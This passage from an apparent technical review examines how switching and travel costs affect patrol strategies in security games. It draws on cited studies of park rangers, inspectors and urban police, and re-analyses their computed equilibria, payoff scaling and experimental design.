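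Liuzzi and colleagues combine the two objectives with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, minimizing $\alpha$ times the attack loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the switching cost. At $\alpha=1$ this is the usual linear program, and at $\alpha=0$ the guard never moves. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for values in between by reducing from a known hard problem, finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. In the reduction, the switching cost is zero between linked nodes and very high between any others, and the loss is the largest probability the guard gives to any one node. The best patrol then spreads its time evenly over the largest such group, so finding the patrol also finds the group.

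The algorithm splits the possible patrols into boxes. In each box it replaces the products of variables with straight-line underestimates and solves a linear program, which gives a lower bound on the cost of any patrol in the box. It discards the box if the bound is no better than the best patrol found so far. It also solves many more linear programs to shrink each box before splitting it again. In one group of tests with 50 locations, the algorithm needed 70 boxes on average. Without the shrinking step, it examined about 112,000 boxes in ten minutes and still hadn't finished.

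The tests used random maps and random losses, with ten games for each of seven weights from 0.3 to 0.9. At 50 locations, the commercial solvers BARON, CPLEX and Gurobi solved none of the games within ten minutes at weights up to 0.8. The new algorithm solved all 70, taking 7 to 33 seconds on average depending on the weight. At 75 locations it solved every game, and at 100 it left seven unsolved after three hours, with a remaining gap of at most 1.2%. Liuzzi and colleagues report computing times but not how far the switching costs changed the patrols.

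*Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) uses similar weights for a website that keeps changing its software configuration to confuse attackers who know the policy. It recommends that a bank put more weight on security than on switching costs, which is a judgment and not a measured exchange rate.

### Patrols that depend on the last move

A guard can save on travel by considering their current location when choosing the next one. *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva, 2021) compares static strategies, which use the same probabilities every round regardless of history, with stationary strategies, in which the probabilities depend on the last location. Its main example is an inspector who travels between possible illegal dump sites. With $n$ sites, a static strategy needs $n-1$ probabilities and a stationary one needs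 $n^2-n$. Finding the best static strategy is nevertheless NP-hard, while standard methods find the best stationary one.

Counting the inspector's travel costs as the polluter's gain makes the game zero-sum. The reason given is that all the sites are unguarded while the inspector travels. When the cost is fuel, counting it this way doesn't change which sites the polluter chooses, as in the augmented game, provided the inspector's moves depend only on the inspector's own past moves.

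Tsodikovich and colleagues multiply all switching costs by a factor $c$ and prove that the value of the game rises with $c$ in straight segments, each flatter than the last. Each stationary patrol has a fixed average travel cost, so its total cost is a straight line in $c$, and the defender picks the patrol with the lowest total. The best patrol therefore changes only at a finite number of values of $c$, and an inspector whose travel costs fall by 1% can usually keep the same patrol. This isn't always true of static patrols. In one example, the best static strategy changes continuously over a range of $c$.

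Their factor is equivalent to Liuzzi and colleagues' weight $\alpha$, with $c=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 1, and 0.9 to 1/9. The weighted version can mislead because its total shrinks towards zero as the weight on switching costs grows, which makes the defender seem to do better as travel matters more.

With two options on each side, the best stationary strategy is always one of two static strategies. The two-site guard who sleeps on location either uses the 1/3, 2/3 lottery every day or always stays at the far site. The loss is 4 plus 4/9 of the moving cost with the lottery and 6 if the guard stays put, so staying put is better when a move costs more than 4.5.

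With more options there are intermediate stages. In one of Tsodikovich and colleagues' examples, the defender can be thought of as moving a valuable object among three hiding places. A searcher who knows where the object was last round checks one of them. Moving the object costs $c$ between the first and second places, $2c$ between the first and third, and $3c$ between the second and third. The defender loses 1 whenever the searcher finds it.

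| Cost factor $c$ | Next hiding place | Chance of discovery | Average moving cost, before multiplying by $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Any of the three, equally likely | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/6 to 3/13 | The same, but never from the second to the third | 2/5 | 0.93 |
| 3/13 to 1 | First or second, equally likely | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Above 1 | Never moves | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns form another cost–loss frontier, and the values of $c$ at which the strategy changes are again the slopes of its lines. As $c$ rises, the defender first drops the move with the highest cost, then the third place, and finally all movement. Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that if every move has a positive cost, a large enough $c$ always makes the defender stop moving and become completely predictable.

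In this example, only the second row needs a strategy that depends on the last location. The benefit of such a strategy can be larger in other games, but it has a limit. If moving costs the same in both directions, some static strategy guarantees at least half as much improvement over the worst possible outcome as the best stationary strategy does.

### How much a cheaper patrol gives away

Staying put more often saves money, but how much it helps an attacker depends on what they can see. Suppose the two-site guard moves on 20% of mornings after a day at the near site and on 10% of mornings after a day at the far one. The guard still spends a third of days at the near site and two thirds at the far one, but now moves on about 13% of days instead of 44%. With a moving cost of 3, this saves 0.93 a day. An attacker who knows only the long-run proportions still has an expected payoff of 4, but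 one who saw where the guard was yesterday can attack the other site and expect 6.8 on average.

A defender who saves on travel doesn't always help a watching attacker. In another of Tsodikovich and colleagues' examples, the defender has four options in a ring, and staying at one or moving to the next costs nothing. Suppose the options are guard posts, with the first and third watching one gate and the second and fourth watching the other. A guard who stays or moves to the next post with equal probability never incurs a travel cost, and an attacker who knows the current post still can't tell which gate the guard will watch next. A guard who chose one of the four posts at random each day would be no harder to predict and would incur a cost for some moves. So Liuzzi and colleagues' guard, who prefers to check the next location on the way, is not always wrong.

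The same conflict arises within a single day's route. In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) describe a park with four areas, three periods of the day and two rangers. A standard algorithm covers the areas with the right probabilities by mixing only three patrol plans, so a poacher who checks one area in the morning can always identify an unguarded area for the afternoon. The paper's remedy is to keep every coverage probability the same but choose the mix of plans with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. In tests on random games where one target leaked information, this did nearly as well as a strategy designed for that leak, and better when the defender was wrong about which target leaked.

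Path costs have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, A and B are on one side of town and C and D on the other. Each site is worth 12, a route on one side costs 1 and a route across town costs 3. The lowest-cost patrol alternates between the two short routes. An attacker who sees whether the patrol visits A then knows the whole route and can hit an unvisited site other than A for a certain gain of 12. If the defender uses all six pairs of sites equally often, the same attacker expects only 6, but the average route costs 2.33 instead of 1. Against this attacker, each unit the defender saves on travel by using only the short routes adds 4.5 to the expected loss.

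Xu and colleagues don't include travel costs, but a budget would fit their method because it adds only one linear constraint. If the average travel cost in the town example is limited to 1.67, the most random mix uses the short routes two thirds of the time, and an attacker who watches expects a payoff of 9. Treating travel cost as a price would require another exchange rate, between travel and unpredictability.

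*Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (Le, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) measures a patrol's unpredictability with a "surprise index", the standard deviation of the time the patrol takes to reach an area divided by the average time. On a four-by-four grid where the patrol visits every area equally often, a nearly fixed circuit scores 0.214, an unoptimized random patrol scores 1.045, and the most variable patrol the paper found scores 1.408. The circuit keeps travel times short, but an observer can predict it almost perfectly.

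Le and colleagues' model has no attacker, so a high score doesn't guarantee good protection. John and colleagues' results imply that a fixed circuit catches every attack that takes longer than one lap. *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance* (2018) does test its patrols against a model of a rational intruder. The patrol whose return times have the highest entropy protected better than several existing methods.

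Travel time can also matter only because the guard has a deadline, as in the zero-sum models with speed limits. In *Regstar* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2021), the guard must reach a target before the attack is complete, and the attacker sees every move, including the direction in which the guard sets off. Patrols that take into account some of the route so far can protect better than patrols that depend only on the guard's current position. This memory helps the guard arrive in time, whereas in the games with switching costs it helps the guard avoid high-cost moves.

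## How much path costs matter in computed games

Models that include the defender's path costs are easier to find than experiments that test whether those costs matter. Vorobeychik and colleagues put a cost on every edge of their map, but ran all their experiments on zero-sum games with no movement costs. Krever and colleagues computed games with a path cost, but they changed the patrol routes at the same time.

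### The price in computing time

Vorobeychik and colleagues wrote three programs for their game, in which the attacker watches the patrol move and chooses when to strike. They tested the programs on rings of sites and on networks with random links, with 100 games per setting. Each target had a random value between 0 and 1, both players discounted future payoffs by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the base had a direct link to every target.

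| Program | Allows edge costs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, general-sum | Yes | Nearly 300 seconds at 9 targets |
| Linear approximation, general-sum | Yes | Under 2 seconds at 9 targets, near its limit at 50 |
| Zero-sum only | No | Under 200 seconds at 1,000 targets |

The run times for the two general-sum programs are for rings, which were easier to solve than random networks. On small rings, all three programs gave the attacker about the same payoff, so the choice between them depends on run time and on what each can model.

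The exact program is slow because it combines yes-or-no variables (whether the attacker waits, which site it hits) with products of unknown quantities. The linear approximation removes the products by restricting each patrol probability to a few values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Steps of 0.1 were small enough in games with 5 to 50 targets. But those games had no edge costs, and steps of 0.1 can't capture a patrol probability that shifts by three percentage points when fuel becomes more expensive.

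Longer attacks make even the zero-sum game slow to solve, because the patrol can then gain by remembering more of its past moves. With ten targets and three-step attacks, a patrol that remembers one move held the attacker to 0.52, and the program took 0.3 seconds. Remembering two moves lowered this to 0.48 in 7 seconds, and remembering three lowered it to 0.47 in 22 minutes. The caption for these results mentions 20 targets and a cost of 0.02 per edge, which could give the impression that the paper tested edge costs, but it doesn't match the table and seems to belong to another experiment.

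A modeller who wants edge costs therefore moves from a program that handles 1,000 targets to one that struggles with 50. This switch looks avoidable if the two sides' attack payoffs sum to zero, both sides discount the future equally, and patrols go on costing money after an attack. The modeller can then keep the zero-sum program and add the expected travel cost to the quantity it minimizes. This adds more products of unknowns, of the kind the zero-sum program already contains, but no yes-or-no variables. Vorobeychik and colleagues did not try this, and in their model patrol costs stop when the attack ends.

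### The elephant park and Chinatown

In the elephant game that Krever and colleagues built with GUARD, two ranger patrols start from any of three bases and protect ten targets against one poacher. If a patrol covers a target, both sides' stakes there fall to a fifth of their uncovered value, based on an estimate that rangers catch 80% of poachers.

The Chinatown game has 23 pieces of infrastructure in Manhattan, three police patrols, five possible bases and one attacker. A target's value is a weight for its type (1.5 for a hospital, 0.85 for a utility pole) multiplied by a term that grows with the logarithm of the local population. Covering a target reduces the value at stake there to a third.

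Krever and colleagues computed the strong Stackelberg equilibrium twice for each game. The support in the table below is the number of options the defender uses with positive probability.

| Game | Targets per schedule | Price per step | Defender's payoff | Support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | One | 0 | −0.390 | 6 | 0.015 s |
| Elephants | Several | 1.17 | −0.207 | 9 | 0.46 s |
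| Chinatown | One | 0 | −0.429 | 11 | 0.03 s |
| Chinatown | Several | 1 | −0.408 | 14 | 838 s |

The path cost and the type of schedule change together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. These effects should also be opposite, since longer routes let a patrol protect more but have higher path costs. According to Sinha, each patrol in the elephant game has 13 schedules when it can cover one target and 52 when it can cover several. Together, the two patrols can cover 55 different sets of targets in the first case and 401 in the second.

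The payoffs in the two rows aren't on the same scale either. GUARD subtracts the patrol costs, then divides every payoff by the largest one in the game. Sinha, who ran the original code, reports that this divisor is 1 for the single-target elephant game and 83.43 for the other. So the rise from −0.390 to −0.207 doesn't mean that longer routes halve the park's losses.

Running time jumps because the program has to list every combination of schedules when patrols cover several targets. Path costs don't lengthen that list. Of the 2,704 joint plans in the elephant game, Sinha keeps only the lowest-cost one for each of the 401 coverage patterns, because the attacker cares only about coverage.

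Krever and colleagues state that path costs and escape routes have a "material impact" on the equilibria because they separate the two sides' target values "nonlinearly". Escape routes can do this in principle, but path costs do not, because a path cost belongs to a route rather than a target and is added to the defender's total cost. None of the reported runs varies the path cost alone.

### What a kilometre counts for

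Sinha gives enough detail to work out how heavily the code weighs travel in the multi-target elephant game. After the first division, the most valuable target is worth 1 to the park. The range of payoffs then implies that joint patrols cost between 20.6 and 82.4. A grid cell is about 4.4 kilometres wide, so one step costs about 5.15, and the lowest-cost plan sends each patrol to a neighbouring cell and back.

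Even this shortest trip costs one patrol 10.3, while covering the best target prevents a loss of at most 0.8. The most worthwhile trip in the game therefore has a cost-to-value ratio of about 13. The threshold rule for hidden patrols assumes one target per trip and no cost for staying at base. Under that rule, a trip isn't worth making if its ratio is above 1, so both patrols would stay at their bases. But GUARD's schedules don't include staying at base, so the patrols have to go out. They would almost always take the shortest trips, whether or not the policy is announced. One extra step costs more than five times the largest loss an attack could cause, so the best policy can include longer patrols on fewer than a fifth of days.

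This result arises because the code rescales the target values but not travel. Because the program divides all values by the largest, doubling the tourism value of an elephant also wouldn't make the park any more willing to pay for fuel. If the path cost were in the same currency as the target values, how far it is worth driving would depend on how much the park values an elephant.

The same rule gives a very different result when everything is in dollars. Each patrol trip costs between $10.30 and $41.20. The ten targets are worth between $2,770 and $16,503 to the park, and coverage saves four fifths of that. Even if every trip cost $41.20, the ten cost-to-value ratios would add up to only 0.074, far below the threshold of 1. So if patrols are hidden and cover one target each, the path cost doesn't change the patrol, but it does change the probability of attack at each target, by less than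 6% of that probability.

The rule doesn't apply to announced patrols or longer routes, but the loss from ignoring travel costs is still bounded. The patrol that is best when travel is free has the smallest loss from attacks, so another patrol can beat it only by saving on travel. The most it can save is the difference in cost between the longest and shortest joint patrols, about $62. The park's expected loss in the single-target game is about $6,400, so a planner who ignored travel costs would do at most about 1% worse.

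All of this uses the game's assumption that a poacher strikes every time the rangers go out. If poachers struck on one patrol day in a hundred, the expected loss would be about $64 a day, and a saving of $62 would no longer be trivial. In the single-target game with hidden patrols, the path cost can't change the patrol as long as poachers strike on at least one patrol day in 13. The frequency of attacks therefore matters more than whether a kilometre costs $1.17 or $1.11, but neither paper estimates it.

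No such calculation is possible for Chinatown, because Krever and colleagues price a block of police patrol at one dollar but score the value of a hospital or a power line without a unit. They multiply that score by 1 for the attacker and 100 for the defender, and the cost of a block of patrol may be large or small compared with the result, depending on the multiplier chosen.

The version Sinha describes can't be exactly the one that produced the published table, because no patrol in it could give the defender more than −0.247, and the published payoff is −0.207. Another published run used the same grid and number of targets, but three patrols and nine time steps. The defender's payoff there, −0.133, is also too high for Sinha's version unless the targets were in different places. The dollar calculation doesn't depend on which version produced the table, but the ratio of 13 does.

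### A poacher who dislikes risk

Sinha built on the elephant game to study how attitudes to risk change a patrol. In this version, nobody knows which of ten places the elephants will be in, and the probability of each place comes from 1,592 recorded positions. Each player gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The parameter θ measures how much, with zero meaning indifference to risk.

When the patrol policy is public, an attacker who is indifferent to risk picks one target. A cautious one splits the attack to avoid the chance of finding nothing. Sinha reports the probability of the most likely target, averaged over several levels of caution in the defender:

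| Poacher's θ | One target per schedule | Several targets per schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.268 |

As the poacher becomes more cautious, the rangers concentrate on the four places where elephants appear most often. The cautious poacher also has only one best response to each patrol in this game, so the rangers no longer depend on the poacher breaking ties in their favor. Their commitments are therefore safer than those that leave the attacker exactly indifferent.

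Sinha then computed patrols from the earliest 70% of the positions and tested them on the rest. Patrols that allowed for risk did essentially as well as patrols that ignored it, and clearly better when schedules covered one target and the poacher was very cautious. With several targets per schedule, the gains were close to zero, which Sinha considers consistent with longer routes being more flexible.

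The payoff scale may be another reason for the near-zero results in the multi-target game. Payoffs in each game run from 0 to 1, and travel costs take up most of that range in the multi-target game. The same reduction in lost wildlife therefore appears about 12 times smaller there than in the single-target game, so a gain of 0.06 in the single-target game would be 0.005 in the multi-target game. This makes the near-zero results weak evidence about whether planning for risk helps rangers who make longer trips.

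The paper's tests of computing speed use invented games with up to 400 targets and no path costs. Each patrol covers one target, and the only limit is the number of patrols.

### Why random games are a poor test

It would be easy to add a path cost to thousands of randomly generated games. Krever and colleagues show why the results would be misleading. They study games with uniformly random values, where an uncovered target costs the defender between 0 and 1 and is worth between 0 and 1 to the attacker, and the two numbers are unrelated. If $T$ is the number of targets, $R$ the number of patrols, $k$ the number of schedules and $\alpha$ the ratio of the longest schedule to the shortest, the defender's expected loss is at most a constant times

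$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{RT}}+\frac1k .$$

In the proof, the defender patrols the attacker's favourite targets just enough to make a less attractive one the attacker's best choice. With 100 targets and one patrol, the defender can do this for any of roughly the top 14. Because the defender's losses are unrelated to the attacker's values, one of those 14 is likely to be nearly harmless. The expected loss at the least harmful one is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 at a typical target.

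The defender has no such option in the elephant game. The poacher's value for a target is between one and two times the park's score for it, so the targets that attract the poacher are usually valuable to the park too. A defender in a random game can also get close to the best result by patrolling only rarely, and needs to patrol less as the number of targets grows. Because this defender travels little, path costs would look less important than they are for rangers who have to go out every day.

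Another problem with random schedules is that a route's cost has nothing to do with the distance between its stops. Krever and colleagues give each patrol the same number of schedules as in the real game but fill them with targets chosen at random, so the targets on one schedule may lie at opposite ends of the park. In a real patrol, much of the effect of travel costs comes from the low cost of combining nearby targets.

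The published comparisons for the elephant game show mixed results:

| Elephant game, several targets per schedule | Defender's payoff | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | −0.207 | 9 |
| Random payoff matrix | −0.035 | 2 |
| Random target values | −0.253 | 1.7 |
| Random target values and schedules | −0.270 | 1.4 |

In slides about the paper, Krever and colleagues call the random games "completely degenerate", both in how few plans the defender uses and in how well it does. The defender does use few plans in every row, but in the last two it does worse than in the real game. Travel costs might explain this. On the scale that Sinha describes, the defender would get −0.253 by running the lowest-cost joint patrol and losing about half the value of the best target. The standard error of that result also rounds to zero, as one would expect if the travel cost were the same in every game and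 much larger than the random values. If so, the defender used so few plans partly because the costs of longer trips were far too high. This is a guess from the printed figures, and only a rerun with the original settings could confirm it.

### Changing only the cost

The missing experiment would be small, because GUARD already has separate settings for the price per step and for single-target schedules. A user could run both types of schedule, with and without travel costs, on the same map. The program would have to divide travel costs and wildlife values by the same number, which makes a step in the elephant game cost about 0.0003 of the value of the most valuable target. It would also need a stay-at-home schedule so that the defender could respond to high travel costs by patrolling less.

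Path costs should then increase in steps from zero. The results should list the coverage of each target, the attack probabilities, the losses from attacks and the path costs separately, because the combined payoff can change smoothly while the patrol changes abruptly. Each run should also evaluate the patrol computed with path costs set to zero, with its actual path costs included in its total afterwards. The difference between that total and the best total is what the defender gains by including path costs in the model.

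The elephant game with several targets per schedule took half a second to solve, so solving it at a hundred different prices would take about a minute. The dollar calculation implies, and a solver could check, that with one target per schedule and hidden patrols, the patrol should stay the same until the price is at least 13 times the current $1.17 per kilometre. Announced patrols could change at a lower price, because the two sides value targets in different proportions and the defender may give up trips that only serve to influence where the attacker strikes.

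The linear approximation could do the same for the game with a watching attacker at 10 or 20 targets, using a finer grid of probabilities and edge costs that rise from zero. Doing this for the Chinatown game would first require a dollar estimate of what an attack on each kind of building costs the city.
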